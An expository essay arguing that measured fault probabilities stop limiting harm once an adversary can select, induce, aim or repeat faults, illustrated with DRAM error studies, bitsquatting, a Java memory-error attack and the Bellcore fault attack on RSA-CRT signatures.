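# Why fault probability stops mattering once an adversary can choose the faults

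## What reliability engineers mean by a fault probability

Reliability engineers estimate how often technical systems fail and design them to fail rarely. In their estimates, they treat faults as chance events, each with some small probability. An adversary who can find a harmful fault and cause it deliberately does not depend on that chance, which raises the question of how much protection a small fault probability still provides.

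### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in the memory that holds a bank balance. The flipped bit is the fault, the wrong balance in memory is the error, and the wrong figure on the customer's statement is the failure. A fault does not always lead to a failure. If the bank's software overwrites the balance before anything reads it, the error disappears and no failure follows. A fault can also remain in a system for years without causing an error, as a bug does in code that never runs. Avižienis and colleagues call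 such a fault dormant and say it becomes active when it causes an error.

Engineers prevent faults, remove them, build systems that tolerate them, and forecast how many remain and what effects they will have. Fault probabilities are part of the forecasting, but designers also use them to decide how much fault tolerance a system needs.

### Failure rates and the operational profile

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time or per use, under stated conditions. Electronic parts fail so seldom that engineers measure their failure rates in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure in a billion device-hours. A part with a rate of 100 FIT fails on average once in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. An operator who runs a hundred thousand of them will see one fail about every four days.

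Reliability is sometimes better measured per demand than per hour. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) uses the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which has to act only when something goes wrong in the plant. The probability of failure on demand describes this system better than a failure rate per year, because the number of emergencies in a year should not affect how we judge the system.

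Littlewood and colleagues picture a fault as a region in the space of all possible inputs to a system. The system fails whenever it receives an input in that region. How often this happens depends on what engineers call the operational profile, the probability distribution over the inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. If F is the failure region determined by the fault, and Q(x) is the probability that users' next input is x, then the probability of failure per use is the sum of Q(x) over every x in F.

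An accounting program that mishandles negative amounts fails more often in some offices than in others. Where one entry in a thousand is negative, it fails once in a thousand entries. In an office that processes refunds, where one entry in ten is negative, the same program with the same fault fails a hundred times as often. The failure rate depends on both the program and its operational profile, which is how often it receives each kind of input. A rate measured in one setting therefore applies to another only to the extent that their operational profiles match.

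### The arithmetic of redundancy

When a single component cannot reach the required failure rate, designers add a second one. Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down safely, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other, the probability that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This calculation is attractive because confirming the one-in-a-million figure directly would take millions of test demands, while a few thousand would provide good evidence for each channel's failure rate.

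For software channels the calculation is wrong, according to Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Careful experiments gave no ground for assuming that separately developed programs fail independently, and in general the pair will fail more often than once in a million demands. The reason is that some demands are harder than others. If channel A has just failed, the demand was probably a hard one, and the chance that channel B fails on it too rises above B's average. The probability of a joint failure is then

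P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two average failure probabilities and θ_A and θ_B are the difficulty of a demand for each channel, that is, the chance that a program of that kind fails on it. The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

The second term can easily be much larger than the first. Suppose 99 demands in 100 are easy and neither channel ever fails on them, while each channel independently fails on one in ten of the hard demands. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But both fail together on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of all demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million expected if failures were independent across all demands. If the two channels failed on exactly the same demands, the second would add nothing, and the pair would fail once in 1,000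 demands.

Duplication still helps. A failure probability of one in 10,000 is ten times better than that of one channel alone, and Littlewood and Rushby point to the flight control systems of Airbus aircraft, which use diverse software and had been through massive operational exposure, apparently without a critical failure. But engineers can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities.

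Multiplying probabilities does work for one arrangement. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain pairs a software protection system of about 100,000 lines of code with a much simpler hard-wired one. An assessor can ask how likely it is that the simple channel's design contains any fault at all. Whether it does has no bearing on whether the complex channel will fail on the next demand. If the assessor knows both the probability of a fault in the simple channel and the probability that the complex channel fails, their product is therefore a safe upper limit on the failure probability of the pair. Even here, the complex channel's probability is for a demand drawn at random from the operational profile.

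### How memory chips rely on it

Engineers apply similar reasoning about independent faults to computer memory, on a far larger scale. Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) explains in detail how they work. Each DRAM cell is a capacitor behind a transistor and stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge. The cells are arranged in a grid of rows and columns. To read any cell, the memory controller opens its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along the row. The cells pass their charge to a row buffer, which then writes it back because reading drains the cells. Charge also leaks away by itself. The specifications for DDR3, the memory generation at the time, guarantee that a cell keeps its data for at least 64 milliseconds, so the controller refreshes every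 row once every 64 milliseconds. Electrically, refreshing a row is the same operation as opening it.

Bits flip when a memory cell loses too much charge, when a particle strikes it, or when part of the chip is defective. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits to guard against these errors, most commonly with a code called SECDED ("single error correction, double error detection"). *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes the usual form in servers, which adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. On each read, the controller recomputes the checks and gets a pattern called the syndrome, which depends only on which bits have flipped. If one bit has flipped, the syndrome identifies it and the controller flips it back. If two have flipped, the syndrome matches no single bit, so the controller can report the error but not correct it. If more than two have flipped, the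 code guarantees neither correction nor detection, and the controller may accept corrupt data as good.

The design therefore relies on two flips in one word being very rare. If each of the 72 stored bits flips with probability p between checks, independently of the others, a word has one flip with probability about 72p and two flips with probability about 2,556p², because 72 bits form 2,556 pairs. For an illustrative p of one in a billion, these probabilities are 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. An eight-gigabyte memory holds about a billion words, so the controller would repair about 77 words in each round of checks and encounter a double flip about once every 360,000 rounds.

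The probability of a double flip grows with the square of p, so checking memory often helps by catching single flips before they accumulate. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) describes Google servers in which a hardware scrubber read through idle memory, typically at one gigabyte every 45 minutes, and wrote back the corrected words.

### What field studies measured

The same work was the first large-scale study of DRAM errors outside the laboratory. It covered most of Google's machines from January 2006 to June 2008. In a year, about a third of the machines and over 8% of the memory modules had at least one correctable error. The average rate was 25,000 to 75,000 FIT per megabit, compared with 200 to 5,000 in earlier studies. Even at the low end of Google's range, a one-gigabyte module would have about 1,800 errors a year. Uncorrectable errors affected 1.3% of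 machines and 0.22% of modules a year. Modules in heavily loaded machines had four to ten times as many correctable errors as others.

Few modules had error counts near these averages. Most had no errors. Among those that did, the median count was between 42 and 167 a year, depending on the type of machine, and the mean was between 20,000 and 140,000. The worst fifth of the affected modules produced over 94% of all errors. A module that had one correctable error was 13 to 228 times as likely as a module without errors to have another in the same month, and its chance of an uncorrectable error was at least 27 times as high. Schroeder and colleagues inferred from this that most of the errors were probably hard errors, which come from a lasting physical defect and recur when software uses the bad cell. Earlier work had mostly blamed soft errors, which are random flips that leave no damage.

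*Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice*, which covers nearly 300 terabyte-years of memory in several production systems, also attributes a large fraction of errors to hard errors. In one set of field data that *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) reviews, 1% of the servers accounted for 97.8% of the correctable DRAM errors.

*Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives more recent figures for DDR4 memory, the generation after DDR3. It reports fault rates of 72 FIT per chip for one vendor and 96 for another. A module of 18 chips would therefore have a chance of roughly 1.1% to 1.5% a year of developing a fault. The difference between these figures and Google's doesn't show that memory improved enormously, because Google counted errors, and a busy program can turn a single fault, such as a stuck cell, into thousands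 of errors. One vendor's chips developed faults at a steady rate, while the other's had many early in life and fewer afterwards.

The corrigendum fixes a bug in the team's analysis that had made some single-bit faults look like two-bit faults. After the correction, about 77% of faults affected a single bit and 23% affected several. With SECDED, faults that cause uncorrectable errors occurred at 17 and 23 FIT per chip, nearly a quarter of all faults. The estimate of 2,556p² omits these faults because it assumes that two flips in the same word come from separate accidents, but one defective row or shared circuit can cause both. In the same analysis, a stronger code called chipkill, which can correct for the loss of an entire chip, left no uncorrectable faults within a single chip.

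In DDR5, the next generation, most errors cluster within a small region of the chip, according to recent field findings summarised by Kim and colleagues in *Cerberus*. That region can still cover up to 16 bits of a single access, because neighbouring blocks of cells share a driver circuit. In their account, SECDED was sufficient when isolated soft errors dominated.

Operators even use this dependence. *M2-MFP* (2025) presents a method for predicting memory failures from error logs, using nine months of data from Huawei Cloud's data centres. Over 70,000 modules had correctable errors, and more than 1,700 of them, about one in forty, went on to fail. If errors struck independently, a module's past errors would not help predict its failure. Independence is therefore an approximation even without an attacker, and a rather poor one for memory.

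### When a small probability justifies confidence

Avižienis and colleagues write the limits of such numbers into their definition of a dependability requirement, which gives the acceptable frequency and severity of failures "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". A small fault probability justifies confidence under these conditions:

- The operational profile is stable, so that the system goes on meeting the inputs and conditions under which someone measured the rate.
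- Dependence between faults is limited, or engineers know its shape well enough to design for it, as they do with chipkill.
- No one selects the faults. People can also induce memory errors deliberately, but in the fleets behind these field studies wear, manufacturing defects and stray particles presumably determined which cells went wrong, and none of these causes depends on how much damage a particular flip would do.

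## The argument, premise by premise

A small fault probability stops justifying confidence when someone starts selecting the faults. Attackers pick a fault for the damage it does, so its rarity in ordinary use may tell a defender very little about how often it will occur during an attack. The argument has six premises:

1. The system has a harmful fault, or could develop one.
2. The adversary can find it.
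3. The adversary can cause it, or can wait until it occurs.
4. The adversary can make it occur at a place or time where it does harm.
5. The adversary can try again after a failed attempt.
6. One success, or a few, is enough.

If all six premises hold, the probability of the fault in ordinary use no longer limits the harm. Ordinary users seldom submit inputs in the failure region F that Littlewood and colleagues describe, so the input probabilities Q(x) sum to a small number over F. An adversary who knows a single input in F can submit it every time. The sum is then 1 for the adversary's uses, even if F contains no other input.

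### What happens when one premise is false

If the system has no harmful fault, the adversary has nothing to use. Engineers can rarely claim that a large system has none, though they may be able to for a small one. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, mentions making the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find its bugs. He doubts that the big software vendors will do this, because it would make applications harder to write.

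Attackers can also turn a harmless fault into a harmful one. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, did this with a program for the Java virtual machine, which runs untrusted software after checking that it respects the limits on what it may access. Their program passes the check, then fills memory with about 105 million copies of one address, laid out so that a bit flip in almost any copy makes the virtual machine mistake one type of object for another. The program can then read and write anywhere in the virtual machine's memory and take control of it. About 70% of single-bit errors in the program's data would allow this. By comparison, in an earlier study they cite, a random single-bit error in the code of ssh, a common remote-login program, had about a 0.1% chance of compromising it.

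Suppose instead that a harmful fault exists but the adversary can't find it. Harm then occurs only as often as chance triggers the fault. How reassuring this is depends on the number of faults, as Anderson shows with invented figures. A large program has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular bug, but should expect to find about one of the million. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year has about a 1% chance of having found the same bug. (Anderson says 10%, which would take 100 million hours, so the attacker's advantage is larger than he claims.) If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers to expect to find one of those, which is still far less effort than the defender spends. The defender does better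 if one measure, such as a new compiler, removes a whole class of bugs at once.

Knowing about a fault doesn't help an adversary who can neither cause it nor wait for it to happen. But waiting is often possible, because an attacker can wait on many machines at once. Govindavajhala and Appel thought that a desktop computer of their day might go several months without a memory error. They pointed out that an attacker could hide the attack program in an application that many people install, and take over whichever machine had an error first.

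An adversary who can't aim can still cause faults, but each one is no more likely to do harm than a random fault. If that chance is one in a thousand, the adversary needs about a thousand faults, and some of the other 999 may crash the system or alert its owner before the attack succeeds. The Java attack largely avoids this problem because a bit flip almost anywhere in the program's data will work.

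If the adversary gets only one attempt, the risk is the success probability of that attempt. Attackers can usually make more than one, but something often ends the series. In tests on IBM's version of the Java virtual machine, a random bit flip anywhere in the computer's memory gave the attacker control with probability p = 0.33 and crashed the system with probability q = 0.13. Otherwise the attack could continue. The probability of gaining control before a crash is

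p + p(1 − p − q) + p(1 − p − q)² + … = p / (p + q)

or about 71%. A more cautious version of the program acted only on flips that it could first check were safe. It passed up some opportunities but caused far fewer crashes, and its chance of winning before a crash rose to about 94%.

Failed attempts can also bring an attacker closer to success. Littlewood and colleagues describe someone who guesses passwords at random and never repeats a guess. If there are n possible passwords, the next guess after m failures succeeds with probability 1/(n − m), which rises with each failure. She could even sell her list of failed guesses to another attacker, who would then have fewer passwords to try.

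Whether one success is enough depends on what the attacker wants. McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003) note in *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security* that spare copies of data help a system survive an attack that destroys some of them, but don't help once an intruder has read the data. A secret key is lost after one success, and a single faulty signature can be enough to reveal an RSA private key. An attacker who earns a fraction of a cent from each failure needs thousands of successes, and may give up if each one takes much work.

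### Four separate powers

"Choosing the faults" can mean selecting among faults that occur anyway, making them occur more often, aiming them, or repeating them. Real attackers often have only some of these powers.

Bitsquatting relies almost entirely on selection. Nikiforakis, Van Acker and colleagues (2013) explain the attack in *Bitsquatting*. Computers hold website names in memory, where a random bit flip occasionally changes a character. The codes for "r" and "2" differ by one bit, so a flip can turn microsoft.com into mic2osoft.com, and whoever has registered mic2osoft.com receives the visitor. The squatter chooses which name to register, but doesn't cause the flip or choose whose computer it happens in.

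Dinaburg, who presented the idea in 2011, estimated that devices without error-correcting memory suffer 614,400 memory errors an hour worldwide. He registered 30 domains of this kind and reported 52,317 requests from 12,949 internet addresses in about eight months. Nikiforakis and colleagues searched daily for nine months for registered names one bit away from those of the 500 most popular websites, and found 5,366. They did not verify Dinaburg's results. Typing slips on common keyboard layouts could not account for 72% of the names they found, and registrations of such names jumped around the time of Dinaburg's talk. This is good evidence that squatters believed in the method, but not that the method worked.

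A bitsquatter changes only the consequences of bit flips, not their rate. Without the squatter, a visitor sent to an unregistered name would get an error. Dinaburg's domains received requests from an average of 59 addresses a day, or about two per domain. That traffic might bring in some advertising money, but a squatter who wanted to reach one particular person would probably never succeed.

Govindavajhala and Appel raised the rate of faults without aiming them. They opened a desktop computer and slowly heated its memory chips with a 50-watt spotlight bulb placed about two centimetres away. Between 80 and 100 °C, isolated bits began to flip at random. A successful attack took about a minute of heating, and in about 15 trials on IBM's virtual machine, the attack succeeded about 71% of the time, as predicted. When they caused too many errors, the operating system often crashed and corrupted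 the software on the disk, so the computer would not restart. A real attacker might have to heat the machine from outside, which they thought could work on a small portable computer but less easily on a desktop.

Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* gives an example that depends on repetition. A residual-current device cuts off the electricity when current leaks from a circuit. Suppose engineers expect one such device in a large building to malfunction once a year and accept the risk on that basis. An intruder gets in through the building's smart meter and reprograms the device so that it malfunctions. Staff reset it, and the next day the intruder does it again. The malfunction now happens daily, 365 times as often as the safety analysis assumed, although the device is no more likely to malfunction on its own.

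This intruder can also choose which device to target and on what day. With Rowhammer, an attacker can gain some of the same control over faults inside a chip, using a program that repeatedly opens one row of memory to flip bits in a nearby row.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A system carries out a million operations a day and suffers one random fault per billion operations, so a fault occurs about once every 1,000 days. One fault in 1,000 is harmful, so a harmful fault occurs about once every million days, or roughly every 2,700 years.

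An attacker can make one aimed attempt per second, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing harm. The attacker needs 1/0.01 = 100 attempts on average, which takes 100 seconds. This calculation doesn't use the natural fault rate. If engineers made random faults a thousand times rarer, accidental harm would come once in a billion days, but the attacker would still need 100 seconds on average.

The same figures show what each power is worth.

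| What the attacker can do | Average wait for harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing: faults strike by chance | 1,000,000 days |
| Wait for a harmful fault on any of a million such systems | 1 day |
| Make every natural fault harmful, without causing more of them | 1,000 days |
| Cause one unaimed fault a second | 1,000 seconds |
| Make one aimed attempt a second | 100 seconds |

Most of the attacker's advantage comes from speed. Going from one fault in 1,000 days to one attempt a second multiplies the rate by about 86 million, while aiming multiplies the chance of harm per attempt by only ten, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A defender who could limit the attacker to one attempt a day would raise the average wait before harm to 100 days without making any fault rarer.

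A limit on the total number of attempts helps too. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299. If the system locks the attacker out after five attempts, the probability is about 5%.

These results assume that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. But a 1% success rate can also mean that the attack always works on one system in a hundred and never on the rest. Repeating it on a system that isn't vulnerable would then achieve nothing. An attacker with a particular target would probably fail, while one who would accept any victim could try different systems and succeed after about a hundred.

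### Satan's computer, gremlins and exploits

Several researchers have made versions of this argument, each focusing on a different part. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) discuss cryptographic protocols, the short message exchanges computers use to identify each other and agree on keys. They assume an opponent controls the network and can alter messages at will. Such a network behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

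One of their examples is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy at night, so it stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing linked the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught the trick to others. Random damage to a card would almost never change one valid account number into another and leave the rest of the strip intact, so the bank could have kept perfect records of damaged cards without learning of the danger.

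Such a flaw can be hard to find, even in a protocol of a few messages. Researchers took 12 years to notice one in a protocol by Denning and Sacco, and 17 years to notice one in a protocol by Needham and Schroeder. To attack the Needham–Schroeder protocol, Charlie waits for Alice to start a session with him, then uses her replies to convince Bob that he is dealing with Alice. Honest users have no reason to do this, so the protocol could work correctly any number of times in ordinary use without revealing the flaw.

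Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would also help with "Murphy's", but said little about what they meant by the name. The security writer Bruce Schneier explained the difference in his foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001). A program for Murphy's computer has to work despite random errors and mistakes, whereas one for Satan's computer has to work while an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail in the worst way, at the worst time and repeatedly.

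McDermott and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, used the contrast to criticize two research communities. They call the source of random faults "gremlins", after the imaginary creatures that British airmen blamed for unexplained aircraft failures. A gremlin has no goal and little skill, but it can get into any component at any stage of the component's life. The opposite extreme is the "hard intruder", a person or team with a valuable goal, great skill, ample resources and little fear of risk.

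Hard intruders cause what McDermott and colleagues call designed faults, which are chosen to violate the assumptions a defence depends on. For example, if one layer of software checks who may change the data, the intruder goes through the operating system beneath it, which makes no such check. If the defence is several copies of a component, the intruder repeats the attack on each copy. Fault-tolerance researchers don't plan for this because, in their models, such a combination of events is practically impossible.

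Security methods have the opposite weakness. Security engineers typically build a few trusted components and show by reasoning that an intruder who controls everything else still can't get past them. The reasoning assumes that nobody can tamper with the trusted components. But a random hardware fault can strike those components as easily as any others, and verification can't prevent it.

The attack on the Java virtual machine illustrates this weakness. Researchers had proved that Java's type system is sound, meaning that a program that passes the check can't misuse data in the way described above. As Govindavajhala and Appel point out, the proofs assume that the computer carries out its instructions faithfully, and one flipped bit makes that assumption false. Their attack also shows that a skilled attacker can exploit random faults. Heating the memory chips produced faults at random, and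 the attacker had prepared a program to take advantage of them.

McDermott and colleagues wanted models that could represent both kinds of fault, and tried a notation called stochastic process algebra on a simple login protocol. In the model, each party may fail permanently after any step with probability 1/k. An analyst can leave these failures out to search for attacks, or include them to study reliability. But because a failed party never recovers, the model may have no stable long-run behaviour from which to calculate a simple reliability figure. They concluded that the notation was promising but not ready for use.

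Ladkin follows a vulnerability through five levels. At level 1, nobody knows it exists. At level 2, someone knows of it but doesn't know which state of the system leads to harm. At level 3, they know the state but not how to bring it about. At level 4, an exploit exists, meaning a way to bring the state about. At level 5, someone has inserted the exploit into the system and only has to activate it.

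Ladkin says that at the first three levels the chance of harm is the same as "in the wild", when the system enters the harmful state only by accident. It becomes enormously higher at level 4, and from there on it depends on whether somebody has the motive, skill and access to use the exploit. He thinks engineers shouldn't call this a probability. The move from level 3 to level 4 can be quick if the exploit is easy to devise, so a low accident rate at level 3 may not last.

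Ladkin assumes for simplicity that harm always follows when the system enters the bad state. When it doesn't, an attacker can increase the harm without an exploit in Ladkin's sense. A bitsquatter can't cause bit flips, but a flip that would have led to an error message now leads to the squatter's website. Even at level 3, the natural rate limits how often an attacker gets an opportunity, but not how much harm each opportunity does.

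### Why security has no fixed operational profile

Littlewood and colleagues argue that security never has the fixed operational profile on which a measured failure rate depends. Attackers create hostile conditions deliberately, and part of their job is to think of attacks nobody has considered. One can in principle list all of a program's possible inputs in advance, but it is not clear that anyone could list all the possible attacks, since these include bribing or blackmailing the staff. As attackers learn about a system, an attack that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined, and whose probability was effectively zero, becomes increasingly likely. Other attacks become less likely as attackers exhaust their possibilities and give up.

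Breaches also differ from ordinary failures in their timing. If a program fails now and then and nobody repairs the fault, the failures follow a simple statistical pattern with a constant average rate. But some security vulnerabilities can be exploited many more times with little effort after the first breach, so breaches come in clusters. The fraud against the British bank probably clustered in this way once the first criminal had explained his method to others. A long period without a breach would then be little help in predicting how soon a second breach will follow the first.

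Littlewood and colleagues were not sure that these differences were differences of principle. Nature also produces inputs that people could have anticipated but didn't, and to a system's owner, an unforeseen input looks much the same whether it comes from nature or an attacker. They suggested that nature at its most extreme may surprise us more than other people, whose culture we largely share. They thought security could perhaps still be treated as a random process, if one is careful about the details, and proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead of elapsed time.

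They are right that surprise is common to both fields. But a rare combination of sensor readings does not become more common because a control program handles it badly. Ordinary users, if anything, learn to avoid the inputs that make a program fail. Attackers look for those inputs and reuse the ones that worked, so Q(x) rises exactly where x is in F. The owner can still assign this a probability, but he can't take it from a failure rate measured before anyone was attacking the system.

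## How one faulty RSA signature reveals the key

The best-known attack that needs only one successful fault is on RSA, a widely used method of signing digital messages. Anyone who sees a single miscalculated signature may be able to work out the signer's private key.

### How RSA signs a message

The signer picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N together with a number e. From p and q she calculates a third number, d, which she keeps secret along with the primes. To sign a message x, which is a number smaller than N, she computes

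S = x^d mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. She chooses d so that raising S to the power e undoes the operation. Anyone can therefore check the signature by testing whether S^e mod N equals x. In practice, software first reduces the message to a short fingerprint called a hash, then pads the hash to the length of N. To forge signatures, an outsider would need d, and the obvious way to get it is to factor N into p and q. For the 2,048-bit numbers in common use, that is far beyond any known method.

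Signing is slow because d is about as long as N. A signer who knows p and q can take a shortcut, called RSA-CRT after the Chinese Remainder Theorem. She works out the signature separately for each prime:

S₁ = x^d mod p and S₂ = x^d mod q

By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number between 0 and N − 1 leaves the remainder S₁ when divided by p and S₂ when divided by q. That number is the signature S, and finding it from S₁ and S₂ takes almost no time.

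The shortcut makes signing about four times faster. In the calculation modulo p, the signer can replace d with its remainder modulo p − 1, which is half as long, so she needs half as many multiplications. The numbers she multiplies are also half as long, so each multiplication takes a quarter of the time if she uses ordinary long multiplication. Each of the two calculations therefore takes an eighth as long as signing directly, and together they take a quarter as long. Almost all RSA software signs this way.

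### Two ways to get the key

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton introduced the attack in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (1997). Cryptographers call it the Bellcore attack because the three worked at Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. An expanded version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), gives the details.

Suppose a bit flips while the computer is calculating S₁, and S₂ comes out right. The computer then sends out a wrong signature, S′, which agrees with the correct signature S modulo q but differs from it modulo p. The difference S − S′ is therefore a multiple of q but not of p, and so

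gcd(S − S′, N) = q

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Euclid's ancient method finds it in moments, even for numbers hundreds of digits long. Dividing N by q gives p, and the attacker can then calculate d just as the signer did.

The attacker needs two signatures on the same message for this, one correct and one faulty. He could get them by asking for the signature more than once, because standard formats added nothing random to the message. Arjen Lenstra, another cryptographer, saw that the correct signature was unnecessary, and described his improvement in a memo dated 28 September 1996, before the Bellcore paper appeared. Since S′ is right modulo q, raising it to the public power e gives back x modulo q. Modulo p it gives something else. It follows that

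gcd(x − S′^e, N) = q

Everything on the left is public except the faulty signature, so one faulty signature on a known message is enough.

Both versions are easy to follow with small numbers. Let p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77, and let e = 7 and d = 43. The message is x = 5. The two halves of the signature are

S₁ = 5⁴³ mod 7 = 5 and S₂ = 5⁴³ mod 11 = 4

The only number below 77 that leaves the remainders 5 and 4 is 26, so S = 26. If a fault changes S₁ from 5 to 1, the computer sends out S′ = 15, the number below 77 that leaves the remainders 1 and 4. An attacker who has both signatures calculates gcd(26 − 15, 77) = gcd(11, 77) = 11, which is q. An attacker using Lenstra's method calculates 15⁷ mod 77 = 71 and gcd(5 − 71, 77) = gcd(−66, 77) = 11.

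Any of the six wrong values of S₁, not just 1, would have revealed the key. They produce the signatures 4, 15, 37, 48, 59 and 70, each of which differs from the correct signature, 26, by a multiple of 11. The attack works for any kind and number of errors, as long as they are all in one half of the calculation. The two halves take up nearly all the signing time, so a fault at a random moment will usually fall in one of them. Being able to aim the fault therefore helps the adversary little here, though it helped a lot in some of the earlier examples.

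The attack fails if both halves are wrong. If S₂ had also changed, from 4 to 3, the signature would have been 36, and gcd(26 − 36, 77) is 1. This simple form of the attack also fails if the attacker doesn't know exactly what the computer signed.

### Why other schemes need more faults

Boneh and his colleagues found similar attacks on other schemes, but these need more faults. For typical key sizes at the time, they estimated about 10 faulty runs for the Fiat–Shamir identification scheme, 1,000 for RSA without the CRT shortcut, and 10,000 for Schnorr's identification scheme.

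In Fiat–Shamir, Alice proves to Bob that she knows a set of secret numbers without telling him what they are. She picks a random number r and sends him r² mod N. Bob names some of the secrets, and Alice replies with the product of r and those secrets. The random r hides the secrets from him. Now suppose one bit of r flips while Alice's device is waiting for Bob's choice, so that her reply contains r + E, where E is a power of two or its negative. Bob already has r², and can calculate (r + E)² from the reply and Alice's public key. He can then solve for r, modulo N:

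r = ((r + E)² − r² − E²) / 2E

In the Fiat-Shamir identification scheme, a fault can change the user's random number r to r + E before she answers the attacker's challenge. The attacker doesn't know E, but it has few possible values, so he tries each one until one fits. That gives him r, and he can then divide r + E out of her answer, leaving the product of the secrets he asked about. If he asks about one secret at a time, each fault gives him one secret, and a typical user had ten.

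An attacker needs more faults to break the other two schemes. Without CRT, an RSA device works through the secret exponent d bit by bit, and a flipped bit in an intermediate result reveals information about the part of d that the device has not yet processed. The attacker needs faults from throughout the calculation to recover all of d. In Schnorr's scheme, a fault reveals one bit of a random number, and the attacker needs at least one fault in each position. If the number has n bits, n × ln(4n) faults give him at least an even chance of success. For 1,024 bits this comes to about 8,500, which is presumably where the estimate of 10,000 comes from. But according to the paper, the random number might have only 160 bits, and the formula then gives about 1,000.

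Someone who can cause a fault every second can collect a thousand in under 20 minutes, so these differences matter much less to them than to someone who waits for natural faults. But the attacks on these other schemes, unlike the attack on RSA-CRT, also require a fault that flips only one bit, or at most a few, in one stored number.

### From theory to the laboratory

Boneh and colleagues list three sources of faults. Latent faults are hardware or software bugs that rarely show up, such as the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor. Transient faults are brief glitches caused by heat, static electricity or an unsteady power supply. Induced faults are those an adversary causes deliberately, usually with physical access to the device.

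As late as 2001 they described their attacks as "currently theoretical" and knew of no published experiments. Because most smartcards had sensors to detect tampering, they also guessed that causing useful faults would cost an attacker more than he could gain. But their own examples include an easier target. Some music players for desktop computers contained a hidden key for decrypting songs. A user who wanted the key could add one random instruction to the player's decryption code and study the garbled output. He would need no equipment and could repeat the attack as often as he liked.

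Later experiments confirmed that induced faults work. Researchers have caused them in smartcards and other hardware many times, according to the review in *Open to a fault* (Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues, 2022), and one team used Rowhammer to obtain faulty RSA signatures without touching the machine. The guess about cost is harder to judge because it depends on what a particular key is worth. A laboratory can show that an attack works without showing that it would be profitable, although an attacker targeting RSA-CRT has to pay for only one useful fault.

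### Keys leaked by natural faults

Some experts still doubted that faults nobody induced could expose keys in practice. One was Peter Gutmann, who wrote the cryptographic library cryptlib. In his mailing-list post *Vulnerability of RSA vs. DLP to single-bit faults* (2014), he argued that modern processors protect their internal memory with error-correcting codes, which leaves mainly faults in external memory. He thought those were a remote danger because alpha particles "aren't predictable and guidable", and one would have to hit exactly the right place at the right time.

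Florian Weimer, a security engineer at Red Hat, tested this on the internet. *Factoring RSA Keys With TLS Perfect Forward Secrecy* (Weimer, 2015) describes a program that connected to web servers and other devices for nine months and looked for wrong signatures. The program relied on a change in how servers used TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Servers had traditionally proved their identity by decrypting a message from the visitor, but many had moved to a method called forward secrecy, in which the server signs fresh data for every connection. In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the visitor can see all of the signed data and the usual padding adds nothing random, so the visitor knows x, as Lenstra's attack requires.

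The program completed about 4.8 billion such connections and recovered 272 private keys, 235 of them from devices made by Hillstone Networks. Devices leaked keys at very different rates. One had apparently stored a damaged copy of its key, and every signature it produced revealed the key. Weimer saw only two leaks in over 90 million connections to a family of Fortinet devices. A device from another maker failed so often that it couldn't complete most of its connections, and it sometimes avoided leaking the key only because both halves of the signature were wrong.

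Gutmann may have been right about alpha particles. Hillstone and two of the other manufacturers used Cavium chips to speed up their cryptography, and Cavium also supplied modified software to at least two of the three. For these devices, defective hardware or software is a more likely cause than stray particles. But his argument that a fault would have to hit exactly the right place was wrong for RSA-CRT, where almost any error in either half of the computation reveals the key. In his reply to Gutmann (2015), under the same title, Weimer conceded that 272 keys might seem few, but pointed out that his program averaged only 200 connections a second, a negligible share of the internet's traffic.

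The owners of these devices had little chance of noticing. Most of the browsers Weimer tested silently retried after receiving a wrong signature, so the user saw nothing unusual. One manufacturer, ZyXEL, had already fixed the problem in 2013, but treated it as a malfunction rather than a security flaw. That was reasonable from a reliability engineer's point of view, since a connection that occasionally fails but succeeds on the second attempt does hardly any harm.

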